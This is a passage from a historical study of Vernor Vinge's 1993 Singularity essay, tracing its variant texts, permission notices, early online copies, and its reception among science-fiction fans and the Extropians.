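In the conference paper, after dismissing built-in rules, Vinge described the good they might do if they worked. He imagined a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities, which could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free. The world would be full of benevolent gods, and Vinge admitted that one of his own wishes might be to become one. The magazine text omits this passage and goes straight from the failure of rules to the question of how bad the post-human era could be. It keeps only a hint of the happier picture, in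 a phrase near the end about unaltered people who might seem to be the masters of godlike slaves.

The Whole Earth Review version omits Good's maxim about treating inferiors well, which Vinge calls the "Meta-Golden Rule", from both places where the conference version used it. The maxim was the closest the essay came to a moral rule that humans could adopt at once, and Vinge had thought that if people managed to follow it, their success might indicate something about how plausible such kindness was in the universe. In the magazine he still expects some kind of ethics to survive the Singularity, but his only example is now a possible rule for distinguishing self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them, which does not address how inferiors would be treated.

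Other cuts did less damage. The magazine text omits the NASA text's reference to a law in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* against making machines in the likeness of the human mind, but keeps the argument that a ban would only let someone else build the machine first. It also keeps the claim that radical ideas would spread faster and faster, but omits Vinge's impression that the delay was down to about eighteen months, which was weak evidence but the only evidence given for the claim.

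It is stranger that the magazine, which had its own online community, left out several passages about what networks might become, good or bad. The magazine text omits Vinge's suggestion that the internet might get to the Singularity first and his tribute to the Usenet "group mind". It also omits his warning that software for running meetings would, in politics, simply enforce the power of whoever made the rules, and his remark that even an internet that woke up together with all mankind could seem a nightmare. He still says that people vastly underestimate the internet.

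The cuts also made the objection about a sinister elite appear to be Vinge's own. In the NASA text he credits it to an informal reviewer, but the magazine text omits that credit and the acknowledgment at the end. Vinge had also told the aerospace researchers that he did not want AI research to be "ignored or less funded". The magazine text, whose readers had no research budgets to defend, leaves out the mention of funding.

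### What happened to the sources

The NASA text has thirty numbered sources, with comments. In one comment, Vinge points readers to a reprint of John Searle's argument against thinking machines because the same book contains an excellent critique of it. The magazine text has twelve numbered notes and a separate list of eighteen "Other Sources", without the comments.

All twelve notes cite non-fiction. Vinge had cited stories by Greg Bear, Larry Niven, Poul Anderson and others in the same way as scientific papers, but here they appear in the second list, which doesn't link them to particular statements, so readers couldn't tell why most of them were cited. In his introduction, Brand remarks approvingly that he knew of no other technical paper with so many references to science fiction.

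This matters for at least one claim, Vinge's statement that "recognition of the cataclysm spread" from the 1960s to the 1980s. In the NASA text he supports it with four sources: a novel by the physicist Hannes Alfvén, Bear's story "Blood Music", and two pieces by Vinge. That is thin evidence, particularly as half of it is his own work. The magazine text has the same sentence without the sources, so a reader could not judge the evidence.

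The second list includes Isaac Asimov's "Runaround", a 1942 story that sets out his laws for robots, though Asimov is never mentioned in the magazine text. Vinge's own copy of the symposium paper has the passage on Asimov's laws but does not list the story. Another version probably had both, and someone later cut the passage without updating the list. *Dune* and "Blood Music" are also still listed, though they do not appear in the magazine text. Brand says only that Vinge revised the piece, and it is unclear from the texts whether he or an editor at the magazine made the last cuts.

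### Early responses

Calvin's article appeared in the same issue, so no printed reply to the magazine text can predate it. It is much less clear how ordinary subscribers reacted. Brand's later use of the idea is better documented.

Brand devoted a chapter of his book *The Clock of the Long Now* to the singularity. In that chapter, *The Singularity* (1999), he credits Vinge with applying the metaphor to human events, but he still treats the fiction as the founding text, citing the *Realtime* stories and an afterword from 1985. He does not name the essay he had introduced to the magazine's readers, though he seems to have it in mind when he says that Vinge thinks the internet might "suddenly awaken". The magazine text has "suddenly awakened" where the NASA text has "suddenly wakened".

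Brand also kept to his 1993 reading. He thinks the Singularity metaphor answers the question of what happens if technology keeps accelerating, and he treats superhuman intelligence as one possible cause among several, alongside self-copying nanomachines. He argues that the mere prospect of a Singularity changes behaviour, because people who believe the future is unknowable stop planning for it and start to admire haste. Vinge had been more interested in the event than in how waiting for it would affect people. Brand assumed that humanity would somehow avoid the Singularity, and thought that warning people early was one way to do so.

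Brand reproduces a slide that Tom McKendree of Hughes Aircraft, a large defence contractor, prepared in 1994 for discussions about military contracting. It shows a series of technologies, each more powerful than the last and each replaced sooner, so that their combined power grows faster than exponentially. Brand calls this a version of the Singularity, but does not say whether McKendree had read about the idea in the magazine or elsewhere. McKendree made the slide within about a year of the Winter 1993 issue, and used it to think about weapons purchases without needing to assume superhuman minds.

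The magazine version stayed in use. *The Transhumanist Reader*, an anthology of essays on the human future, includes Vinge (2013), *Technological Singularity*, which has the magazine's title and opening. The philosopher Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography mixes the two versions. It lists Vinge's essay as pages 88 to 95 of *Whole Earth Review* number 81, but gives NASA's title and quotes the opening of the NASA text.

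## Copies on Usenet, Gopher and the early web

At the end of 1993, a reader who wanted Vinge's essay needed a library with NASA's microfiche or a copy of *Whole Earth Review*. An electronic copy was much easier to share, and Vinge had already given readers permission to make one.

### Two permission notices

Copyright law reserves copying to the author, so anyone who wanted to put someone else's essay on a public computer was supposed to ask first. Vinge made this unnecessary by adding a short notice under his title. The notice exists in two versions, however, which allow different things.

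The magazine text carried a notice that the article "may be reproduced for noncommercial purposes" by anyone who copied all of it, including the notice. A student could therefore put it on a university server, a teacher could hand it out in class, and a mailing list subscriber could send it to the rest of the list, but a publisher could not sell it. The notice didn't mention translation, which the law treats as a separate right, so a careful translator would still have had to ask permission.

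Vinge's page at San Diego State has a more generous notice. It permits "verbatim copying/translation and distribution" of the whole article "in any medium", provided that the notice stays in place. It doesn't prohibit commercial use, so a publisher could sell copies without asking him. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, has reprinted this version under an image generated with Midjourney.

Both notices allowed anyone who received a proper copy to make more copies, as long as they copied the whole essay. Someone who wanted to post only the most alarming paragraphs had to rely on the ordinary right to quote.

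Vinge's fiction was harder to share online than his 1993 essay, which anyone on the Cypherpunks mailing list could have posted in full without worrying about permission. In January 1995, Angus Patterson asked the list whether anyone had scanned "True Names", which was out of print. He knew that a scan would be unauthorized and wondered whether somebody could ask Vinge. Timothy May, one of the group's founders, owned a scanner and had already used it on at least one paper in an online archive. But May (1995) replied in *Re: True Names* that the story was too long to scan and that doing so would "bring on heat". He recommended used bookstores instead.

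### The Electronic Newsstand

The Electronic Newsstand, a business that sold magazine subscriptions through Gopher menus, put the magazine text on the internet. It opened in July 1993 as a joint venture between *The New Republic*, a political weekly, and a firm called The Internet Company. *Browser's Paradise* (Dearth and Vizza, 1994), written by the Newsstand's founder and its vice president, explains that each publisher's menu had the current table of contents, one or two articles from each issue, a description of the magazine, an archive and a subscription offer. Anyone could read the articles for free.

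Jeffrey Dearth, who was also president of *The New Republic*, hoped that people who sampled a magazine would go on to buy it. He had tried this in 1992 on America Online, a commercial network, and sold some subscriptions. He and Vizza thought it would particularly help small magazines, which struggled to get shelf space in shops. In a press release that Farber (1993) forwarded as *Electronic Newsstand*, Robert Raisch of The Internet Company gave a different reason for the free articles. He said Internet users were used to sharing information openly, so a publisher who wanted their business had to give something away.

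The Newsstand had about 2,000 accesses a day in its first week and over 30,000 by the spring of 1994, when it carried more than eighty magazines. These totals cover all the magazines, and one person could account for many accesses, so they don't show how many people opened Vinge's essay.

*Whole Earth Review* is not on the lists of magazines that joined at the start, so it must have signed up later. The Newsstand's file of Vinge's article contains the essay and Brand's introduction. The Newsstand normally took its samples from the current issue, so the file probably went up in the winter of 1993–94, although someone could have added it to the archive later. If it went up that winter, it is the earliest electronic copy with even a rough date. Publishers usually offered only one or two articles per issue, which suggests that somebody thought Vinge's would attract subscribers.

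The file also contains conflicting copyright notices. Near the top, Vinge claims copyright and permits noncommercial copying. At the bottom, a footer assigns the copyright to the publisher and strictly forbids "unauthorized copying". The footer refers to "the publisher in whose directory this file appeared", so the Newsstand evidently attached the same words to every file without checking its contents. The footer could not revoke Vinge's permission to copy the essay. But Vinge could not authorise anyone to copy Brand's introduction, which comes before his notice and isn't part of the article.

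### How to tell one copy from another

Many people who put the essay online did not say which version they were using, and some probably did not know there was more than one. Small differences between the versions usually show where a copy came from. The table compares four versions: Vinge's own page, a copy once kept on a personal site called Mindstalk, the copy on Hans Moravec's site at Carnegie Mellon, and the Newsstand's file.

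| | San Diego State | Mindstalk | Carnegie Mellon | Electronic Newsstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Section headings | Unnumbered | Unnumbered | Numbered | Numbered |
| Sources | 30 | 32 | 12 notes and 18 others | 12 notes and 18 others |
| Asimov's "Runaround" | Not listed | Number 3 | Among the others | Among the others |
| The imagined captive is | "confined to your house" | "locked in your home" | "locked in your home" | "locked in your home" |
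| The captive gets out by | "helpful advice" | "helpful advice" | "a way to escape" | "a way to escape" |
| Notice | Any medium | Noncommercial | Noncommercial | Noncommercial, with the footer |

The San Diego State page is the easiest copy to trace, because its abstract, its unnumbered headings and its thirty sources all match the NASA text. But its headnote mentions the magazine printing, so Vinge wrote that part after the symposium. The "(c) 1993" on the page is the year of the essay, and he could have put the page online at any time after that.

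The Mindstalk copy, Vinge (1993), *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, seems to match the text on Vinge's own page except in its citations. It lists Asimov's "Runaround" as source number 3, which raises every later number by one, so Charles Platt is number 20 instead of 19. A new entry at the end, number 32, gives Vinge's name, the words "To Appear" and a smiley. Vinge cites it where he writes that he sees only the "glimmerings" of an ethics for the new era.

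The wording is also a mixture. This third version keeps most of the passages that the magazine cut, including the willing slave and Good's maxim about inferiors, but many sentences have the magazine's phrasing. It may have come before the magazine text, or someone may have made it later by combining the other two.

The wording of one sentence suggests that the third version came before the magazine's. The NASA text gives the first route to the Singularity as "The development of computers that are 'awake'". In the third version this becomes "There may be developed computers that are 'awake'", and in the magazine the computers "may be developed". An editor would naturally smooth the third version's awkward wording into the magazine's. It is much harder to imagine anyone making the magazine's sentence clumsier.

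The third version also explains the stray "Runaround" entry in the magazine's list, because it has both the passage on Asimov's laws and a citation to the story. If Vinge sent Brand something close to this text, his own revision was fairly light, and most of the heavy cuts came later, probably at the magazine. The headnote on the Mindstalk copy must have been written after the revision, because it refers to the magazine version as already published.

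Moravec attended the symposium, but the copy of Vinge's essay on his site has the magazine text. It also shares four mistakes with the Newsstand's file, where stray spaces split words into "an other", "predic ted", "nat ure" and "mi ght". People who study manuscripts treat shared mistakes like these as the best evidence of common descent, because two copyists working independently may easily both get a word right but are unlikely to split it in the same place.

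The positions of the spaces suggest how they got there. They occur only in the three longest paragraphs, and each comes about 1,024 characters after the previous one or the start of the paragraph. Programs often handled text in blocks of that size, so a program probably split the long paragraphs into blocks, and somebody later joined them with a space at each cut. Both copies also misspell the physicist Hannes Alfvén's name as "Alfvin", a mistake with a similar cause. In a common character code, é is number 233 and i is number 105. A system that keeps only seven of a character's eight bits turns 233 into 105 because the lost bit is worth 128.

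Both copies therefore go back to the same damaged file. The surviving Newsstand file, found in a later e-book collection, lacks a note number that the Carnegie Mellon copy has after Good's name, so the Carnegie Mellon copy does not seem to come directly from it. The simplest explanation is that both come from an earlier version of the Newsstand's file, or from whatever the magazine supplied.

Somebody also changed the top of the Carnegie Mellon copy, whose text is the *Whole Earth Review* version. It has no introduction by Brand, and its headnote, which matches the one on the Mindstalk copy, describes the *Whole Earth Review* version as "slightly changed". A visitor would naturally assume that the text below was the original conference paper.

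These tests also work on fragments. The listing on ManyBooks, a free e-book site, shows only a short extract from Vinge's essay. The extract includes the end of the passage on Good's maxim, which the magazine cut. The listing also has the noncommercial notice, which is missing from Vinge's own page. The e-book is therefore probably the third version.

The Mindstalk copy reached readers far from its host. A computer engineering department in Bangkok has a printout of that copy of Vinge (1993), marked with the year 2554, which is 2011 in the Western calendar. A site about magnetic resonance imaging has another printout, from January 2022. Both have a misplaced underscore after "Intelligence Amplification" in the third heading, left over from a plain-text file that used underscores to mark italics.

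### The missing early postings

No Usenet posting of the essay dated from 1993 to 1996 has come to light, nor has any posting about where to find it. Usenet would have been an obvious place for the essay to circulate, since the organisers had advertised the symposium there. No dated copy from those years has come to light in FTP archives either. The surviving archives have gaps, so someone may still find a posting or a copy.

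The Electronic Newsstand is the most likely source of an early Usenet pointer to Vinge's essay. Dearth and Vizza say their staff posted excerpts from articles to newsgroups that might be interested and directed readers to the Newsstand for the rest. They do not say which articles. If the staff did this with Vinge's essay, Usenet readers first saw it as an advertisement for magazine subscriptions.

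The earliest dated mention of the essay found on any network is from the Cypherpunks mailing list. On 12 July 1994, May told the list about a weekend gathering that Vinge had attended, in a message quoted in the reply *Re: "True Names," chat with Vinge, and Cypherpunks* (1994). The topics included wormholes, the problems with nanotechnology, the Singularity and the O. J. Simpson case. Another subscriber, Benjamin McLemore, asked whether Vinge had a newer estimate for the Singularity. He had seen an article by Vinge "a while back" and thought the dates were 2013 to 2030.

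This was very probably the 1993 essay, though McLemore got one of the dates wrong (Vinge wrote 2005 to 2030). McLemore doesn't say where he saw it, and he might have read it in the magazine, on the Newsstand or in a copy from a friend. His message therefore shows only that the essay had reached someone on the list by then.

McLemore also wanted to start a "Singularity Watch", a web page or e-mail list for news that might point to a coming breakthrough. His examples were the human genome project, quantum teleportation, quantum computing and an odd result from a German physics experiment. He expected the Singularity somewhat later than Vinge did, perhaps in 2050.

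May (1994), in a message with the same title, thought this was a bad idea. He reported that Vinge was "not at all strident" about his dates, and said he was more strident in doubting them. He thought progress was slow, researchers had not solved the conceptual problems, and there was no good economic incentive to keep going through the long stretch before the work paid off. He considered most of the technology news that people passed around to be marketing hype. He also worried that his friends, many of whom already had too many exciting things to study, would see no reason to design something as boring as a chip with ten million transistors if they thought the Singularity was coming on 13 February 2016.

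Brand later expressed a similar worry in *The Clock of the Long Now*. May thought quantum teleportation and quantum computing were probably not real, but physicists have since achieved both. His point about McLemore's list was fair, though, because Vinge's argument requires no new physics, only a computer intelligent enough to design a better one. Most of McLemore's examples would therefore have been weak evidence of whether the Singularity was near.

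### Web pages in the later 1990s

By the second half of the 1990s, people discussing the Singularity online could point each other to a copy of the essay, which was useful because many of them remembered it badly. On a mailing list in October 1997, a reader without web access wrote that he recalled nothing in it about the web becoming intelligent. Clemmensen (1997) agreed in *Re: Singularity*, explaining that Vinge's work was older than the web.

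The next day Sullivan (1997), in another message titled *Re: Singularity*, quoted the essay's second route, in which a large computer network wakes up, and gave the address of a copy on a student site at a Swedish university. In the quotation, the network's users are in brackets and the network wakes up as a single "entity", while the magazine text has no brackets there and has the plural "entities". So if Sullivan was quoting from the Swedish copy, that copy was either the NASA text or the third version.

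Other people had begun to write their own pages. In November 1996, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his work on the risks of AI, suggested in a discussion about nanotechnology that people might also redesign their minds to think millions of times faster. In *Nanotechnology*, he referred readers to his web page, which he said answered what, how, when and why, though probably not correctly. When the economist Robin Hanson set up a page for a debate on Vinge's idea in 1998, he could already link to two other sites with commentary. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) calls the 1993 essay Vinge's "first article on the topic", overlooking his 1983 *Omni* column.

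The Mindstalk copy had links of this kind. One at the top led to a Singularity section on a Swedish site about transhumanism. At the bottom, the owner linked to a page of Vinge material and to his own reply, which argued that the Singularity need not be incomprehensible. These links appear in the 2022 printout, however, and the owner may have added them long after the 1990s.

Personal pages were not very dependable hosts. In February 2000, Robert Bradbury recommended a copy on his own site to a mailing list, but had to add a numerical address because the site's name was not working properly. He said the problem would take a while to fix. The permission notices gave some protection, because if one copy disappeared, anyone who had saved it could post another without having to contact Vinge.

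In *Singularity information*, Bradbury (2000) calls the essay the "original reference" for the Singularity, although Vinge quotes earlier thinkers in it. The essay was convenient to cite in 2000 when explaining the term to a stranger, who could read the full text immediately for free.

### Two reported translations

On his list of non-fiction, Vinge links to Belorussian and Punjabi translations of the essay but does not say who made them. He writes "I am told" that they exist, which suggests that he had not checked them.

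The Belorussian translation was on a site about web hosting, and the Punjabi one was on a British site for discount codes. Neither business has an obvious interest in superhuman intelligence. They may have offered free translations to get links in return, since search engines tend to rank a site higher when respected pages, such as a professor's university page, link to it. There is no direct evidence of what either company intended. The San Diego State notice allowed them to publish the translations without asking.

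## Science-fiction writers and fandom

Many science-fiction readers had read about the Singularity before Vinge presented it in Ohio. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for "Singularity" cites a story by Marc Stiegler from the April 1989 issue of *Analog*. A character in the story describes a time when technology will change so fast that trying to keep up will overwhelm people. The character credits this idea to "Vernor and Vinge", as though he were two people.

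Fandom already had the idea, and roughly the right name for it, four years before the symposium. The essay also gave science fiction an unusually important role. Vinge told aerospace researchers that novelists had been among the first to sense that the Singularity was coming, and he cited their stories to support his argument.

### Stories as evidence

Nine of the thirty sources in the NASA text are works of fiction, two of them by Vinge. To illustrate how quickly the change might come, he cites Greg Bear's "Blood Music," in which it takes hours. Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die" (1962) shows that writers had long dreamed of connecting brains directly to computers, and Vinge then discusses real experiments on joining nerves to silicon. He uses his own "True Names" to illustrate a possibility he thinks far-fetched, a mind with human ability that runs slowly on weak hardware.

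Vinge cites other stories to show what the future might feel like. He says Larry Niven's "The Ethics of Madness" (1967) has the most chilling picture he has seen of a mind that lives forever without growing. He cites Michael Swanwick's *Vacuum Flowers* for the nightmare of an internet that wakes up along with all mankind, and Frank Herbert's *Dune* for the law against thinking machines. Olaf Stapledon's *Star Maker* is his example from a time when writers could set such things millions of years in the future.

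A story is poor evidence that something will happen. Bear invented the timescale of hours in "Blood Music", so it is no guide to how fast a real Singularity would be. The Niven and Swanwick stories are more useful, because Vinge cites them only to show that an outcome that sounds pleasant could be horrible, and a well-imagined case can show that. Fans also had an advantage here, since anyone who had read *Vacuum Flowers* could see from the reference alone what Vinge feared, while an engineer who hadn't would have had to find the book.

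Vinge was also citing his colleagues in hard science fiction. Samuelson's *Modes of Extrapolation*, which introduces a set of scholarly articles on the genre, names ten authors who wrote it regularly, including Anderson, Bear, Niven and Vinge.

### The wall across the future

Samuelson treats extrapolation as an essential element of science fiction that hard science fiction particularly emphasises. A writer starts from what scientists and engineers can do now, works out what they may be able to do later, and puts characters in the resulting world. Vinge complained that this method had begun to defeat itself. A writer who honestly extrapolates computers for a few decades gets minds more intelligent than the writer's own. Those minds would make the important decisions, so the plot would depend on what they wanted, which the writer can't work out. The writer can leave them out and make the future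 implausible, or include them but have them behave like clever people, because the writer doesn't know how to write anything else.

Setting a story further in the future doesn't help, because that leaves more time for the Singularity to happen first. Vinge calls this "an opaque wall across the future". He writes sadly that even interplanetary civilisations, one of the most familiar settings in the genre, now seem to lie beyond it.

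Vinge had described the problem in his *Omni* column ten years before the essay, writing that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible. By 1993 he thought other arts would face the same problem. He had heard comic-book writers worry about how to produce spectacular effects once ordinary technology could create anything visible.

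Vinge says that "more and more" writers felt the wall, but he doesn't name any of them, so he may mostly be reporting his own experience and his friends'. Samuelson saw no crisis and thought hard science fiction had been as close to a golden age in the previous decade or so as it had ever been. Both men could be right, because there are many ways to write a good story without imagining what lies beyond the wall.

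SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* describes several ways to write about the Singularity. A writer can show it through characters it only partly affects, such as the chimpanzee in Vinge's "Bookworm, Run!", or through people who are immune to it, as in "Blood Music". Some novels stop before it happens. Charles Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003) begins long after it, and in his *Accelerando* (2005) characters who remain essentially human watch from outside while others rebuild the solar system. In Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*, travellers skip the event and wonder where everyone has gone.

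The Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow* points out a drawback of this freedom. If nobody can extrapolate past the Singularity, one picture of what comes after it is as good as another, and both careful and lazy writers can appeal to Vinge to justify theirs.

### How *A Fire Upon the Deep* gets round it

Vinge's most elaborate solution was to change the laws of physics. In his Zones of Thought, the further a place is from the centre of the galaxy, the more intelligent a mind or machine there can become. Superhuman Powers exist near the outer edge. Earth is much further in, in the Slow Zone, where a Singularity is impossible. Vinge first used the Zones in "The Blabber", a novelette in a 1988 collection, and then built *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) around them. Much of the novel takes place among beings a reader can understand, including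 the Tines, doglike animals that form a single mind when several are together.

In an interview with the online magazine Strange Horizons, Vinge called the Zones "a very tunable restriction on progress". By sending characters inwards or outwards, he could lower or raise the intelligence of whatever they met. He could also include godlike minds without explaining their thoughts, because those minds were mostly somewhere else.

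The novel puts Earth in the Slow Zone, which resembles a future that Vinge describes in the essay but thought less likely than the Singularity. At a convention in 1996, he said technology in the Slow Zone improves for a while and then tails off, because software gets too complex and hardware stops improving. The essay gives almost the same account of what people would see in the real world if the Singularity were never going to happen.

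The trick works only for a writer who is willing to invent new physics, so it would not help with a realistic story about Earth in 2050. It also caused Vinge trouble in the prequel, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), where he had to avoid anything like the internet, as he told Salon (1999). The galactic civilisations in the first book communicated through something like Usenet. The web had arrived since then, but the prequel was set in an earlier age, which could hardly have a better network.

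### Vinge's standing in 1993

*A Fire Upon the Deep* was in contention for awards throughout the year of the symposium. The Science Fiction Awards Database's *Nebula Awards 1993* lists it on the ballot for best novel. Professional writers vote on that award, and the ceremony was on 18 April, less than three weeks after Vinge spoke in Ohio. Connie Willis won with *Doomsday Book*. She also won the readers' poll run by the trade magazine *Locus*, in which Vinge came fourth, according to the database's *Locus Awards 1993*.

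He did better with the fans who voted for the Hugo. The Hugo Awards' *1993 Hugo Awards* records that Vinge and Willis tied for best novel at ConFrancisco, that year's World Science Fiction Convention. Fancyclopedia's *1993 Best Novel Hugo* dates the presentation to 5 September.

Vinge also had a reputation among fans for understanding computers. Abbate recounts that soon after "True Names" came out in 1981, Marvin Minsky made it the focus of a keynote speech at a science-fiction awards banquet. In 1993 Vinge's new novel, *A Fire Upon the Deep*, was popular with the people who ran and used the networks. *Available via FTP, online or on CD-ROM*, a newsgroup announcement for an electronic anthology of award nominees, promised a special edition of the novel. The announcement called it one of the most talked-about books on the net and pointed readers to active discussion in rec.arts.sf.written,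 the main Usenet group for written science fiction.

This was an advertisement, but its explanation is plausible: people on Usenet liked the book because it made fun of Usenet. No discussion of the essay in that group from the same period has been found.

### Which Vinge the fans were reading

Interest in the novels can easily be mistaken for interest in the essay. Brand had asked for the essay because of *Marooned in Realtime*, and many fans seem to have learned of the idea from the same book. Hal Finney said in a 1998 mailing-list post, *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, that he had first come across the idea there. He also noticed that the novel hints at a different cause from the essay's, since the people who vanish seem to have joined a group mind through something like telepathy, with no sign that an advanced AI was responsible. A fan who knew only the novel could therefore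 believe in "Vinge's Singularity" without having encountered the essay's argument about machines that design better machines.

Some fans were already tired of the subject by the spring of 1994. The critical magazine *Science Fiction Eye* printed a mock description of an illness, quoted by the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, whose sufferers talk excitedly about the Singularity and see no point in working in "doomed" industries. They find microelectronics boring and genetic engineering obsolete. The anonymous writer assumes that all readers have seen such people. Timothy May expressed a very similar worry in earnest about his friends and chip design on the Cypherpunks list that July, and perhaps both writers had the same people in mind. The magazine version of Vinge's essay had been out for only a few months, so the joke could just as well be about enthusiasts who had picked up the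 idea from his fiction.

The best record of a convention is from Evolution, the 1996 British national convention, which met at a Heathrow hotel from 5 to 8 April with Vinge as its American guest of honour. In *Vernor Vinge*, the convention's introduction to him, Bisson says it was Vinge's first appearance at a British convention. Bisson describes *A Fire Upon the Deep* and "True Names", and says Vinge began to explore an upcoming "Singularity" in the books collected as *Across Realtime*. He doesn't mention the 1993 essay.

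But the programme did include a panel called "Living Through the Singularity". *Evolution*, an attendee's report, has notes on it. The panel contrasted a "hard take off", over in days, with a "soft take off" lasting 100 to 150 years, which people living through it would hardly notice. Its examples were "Blood Music" for the hard kind and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* for the soft, both of which Vinge cites in his essay. The panellists also argued that people simulate reality in their heads and would build devices to do it faster and better. Vinge gives the same explanation for why progress would accelerate. The notes don't list the speakers or mention the essay, but at least one speaker probably knew it, and Vinge may have been on the panel.

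But the soft version is hard to reconcile with Vinge's argument. He expected the Singularity to come faster than any earlier technical revolution, and a change that takes 150 years and bothers nobody would hardly be a wall. Someone also asked a question he had not considered in quite this form: what if a thousand people could have immortality and infinite intelligence, but only by destroying the solar system?

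Vinge's essay for the same convention, *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?* (1996), repeats his forecast that computers would probably attain superhuman power within thirty years, but mostly argues that the result need not be cruel. He says people fear what comes next because they remember how humans treat animals. He offers bacteria and business corporations as other models of competition. Bacteria swap genes across a huge range of types, so useful solutions survive even when their original owners lose. Few people in corporations die from the competition, and the losers' knowledge can pass to the winners. He imagines superhuman minds living somewhat like this on a worldwide network, joining together for a hard problem and then splitting up again.

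He had given the example of bacteria in a few sentences on the closing panel in Ohio. The longer version is attractive, but it reassures us about knowledge more than about people, because a bacterium is still dead even if its genes live on. Vinge admits as much about humans when he says that this future would undermine the idea of a persistent self.

Not every fan of Vinge's fiction welcomed his forecasts. In November 1996, a mailing-list subscriber named Crosby said he preferred the Vinge who wrote *A Fire Upon the Deep* to the one who speculated about a coming Singularity. Someone signing as "Twirlip of Greymist", a name based on a contributor to the novel's galactic network, replied in *Re: Zones of Thought* that the two could not be separated. Twirlip said that most of Vinge's thinking on the Singularity came before the novel, and that the Powers in it were civilisations that had been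 through one.

Over the next few years the word became a standard way to introduce him. Mark Olson reviewed Vinge's career for a New England fan club and titled the survey *Singularity*. When Vinge was a guest of honour at the 2002 World Science Fiction Convention in San José, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford wrote in a tribute that it might take a mathematician to think the idea through. Vinge had told *Locus* in January 2001 that almost all his science fiction dealt with the idea. In that interview he mentioned the 1993 essay as a talk that NASA had asked him to give in "'92 or '93".

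Newcomers could get the order of events wrong. Means (2003), in *Science Fiction*, writes that he looked into the idea after a debate between Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He concluded that Vinge had first written about it ten years earlier, which is when the essay appeared, but the column and the novels came before it. Vinge invited him to the San José convention, Means's first of that size. Means was surprised to find an "almost messianic" belief in technology there, but the ideas he met everywhere were those of Isaac Asimov and Moravec. He reprinted pieces by both Moravec and Vinge in the art-and-technology journal he edited.

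*Murder in deep time* (2009), a rereading of *Marooned in Realtime* on the publisher Tor's website, still credits the novel with introducing the Singularity. Its writer was preparing for a panel on the subject at that year's World Science Fiction Convention. On the same site, *A Book to Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction* (2017) quotes the essay's line about the end of the human era, then explains the Zones in *A Fire Upon the Deep* as Vinge's way around this problem. By then a reader could come to that novel through the essay, although Vinge had published the novel first, in 1992.

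### "The Rapture for nerds"

Other novelists used the idea and made fun of it. In Ken MacLeod's *The Stone Canal* (1996), a speaker promises that people will one day control the Singularity as they learned to control fire, though Vinge had argued that such control was impossible. Damien Broderick wrote a non-fiction book about the Singularity in 1997, and Paul Di Filippo parodied it in his story "Otto and Toto in the Oort". When Strange Horizons asked Vinge about the story and about his influence on the genre, he answered modestly that people who thought about technical progress mostly ran into the problem independently. If he was right, a Singularity in another writer's novel doesn't prove that the writer had read him.

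In *The Cassini Division* (1998), one of MacLeod's characters calls the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds," a joke that has lasted. This is the earliest documented use of the phrase. The Rapture is an event in which some evangelical Christians expect God to take believers up to heaven. The Los Angeles Review of Books rightly calls MacLeod's use of the phrase clearly dismissive, but in the plot the nerds turn out to have been right, since they had become superhuman minds and were conscious.

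Readers soon began using the phrase outside the novel. Shalizi used it in the title of an admiring review, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, and it gradually became "the rapture of the nerds". Stross used that wording, crediting MacLeod, in an interview that Canavan (2008) quoted on his blog. Stross thought Vinge's idea was powerful, but he objected to writers who had misunderstood it and used it as "magic pixie dust" that could do anything. He and Cory Doctorow later titled a novel *The Rapture of the Nerds*. In The WELL's *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), a reader was sure the phrase had appeared in an earlier book and guessed that it was one of Stross's. Another reader pointed out that the phrase was, more or less, MacLeod's.

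The novelist Jo Walton had a more practical complaint, that the Singularity was harming science fiction. In an argument about this on the physicist Chad Orzel's blog, one commenter replied that writers had always faced such questions. In the 1950s and 1960s, the commenter said, anyone writing about the year 2000 had to explain how the Americans and Soviets had avoided destroying each other. (In 1983, Vinge had instead needed such a war to happen.) Another commenter was willing to bet that Walton had never read Vinge's article, but was told they would lose.

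The charge of disguised religion is fairly easy to support from the essay. Vinge writes of transcendence and benevolent gods, says immortality would be achievable, and ends with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes "when it has passed beyond the scale of our comprehension". In the 1998 debate, one contributor to the *comments on Vinge's Singularity* presented the idea as the latest phase of a long history, but still thought a singularity very likely.

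In *Will the "Geek Rapture" Nonsense Ever Stop?*, the pseudonymous blogger Singularity Utopia (2011), annoyed by an article on the novelist William Gibson's "geek rapture", gives the usual defence that the Singularity is the opposite of religion because it depends on confidence in human skill, not faith in supernatural powers. This addresses who is supposed to bring the Singularity about, but because people can hope for rescue from death by engineers as easily as by God, it doesn't answer the critics' suspicion that this hope is why people believe in the Singularity.

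A better answer is in Vinge's own work, which doesn't promise a rescue. In the essay, humans may go extinct, and nobody is spared for believing in the Singularity. Even survivors may not remain themselves. When Kevin Kelly pressed him on this in *Singular Visionary*, a June 1995 *Wired* interview, Vinge compared a person's essence to a thimble of indigo dye. Poured into a bathtub, the dye still turns the water quite blue. After a few million years of growth, it would be like pouring the dye into a swimming pool, and towards the end of time, into the Atlantic.

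The joke comparing the Singularity to the Rapture persisted. In 2012, James Patrick Kelly and John Kessel alluded to it in the title of their anthology *Digital Rapture*, which reprinted Vinge's essay alongside fiction by some of the writers who had borrowed from it or argued with it.

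## The Extropians' magazine and mailing list

The Extropians were a transhumanist movement that two graduate students, Max More and Tom Morrow, started in California in 1988. By the time Vinge spoke in Ohio, they had a magazine, a mailing list and a set of written principles, and they were already discussing most of the technologies in his essay. The evidence suggests that they had taken the idea of the Singularity from his fiction some years earlier, and that they made it much more cheerful.

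### How the movement began

More grew up in Britain as Max O'Connor. In the Ottawa Citizen (1995), he recalled the 1970s as a miserable decade when "everyone thought the world was going to end" and nobody was thinking about the future. At Oxford he became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American firm that freezes people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. He then went to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy and met Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow.

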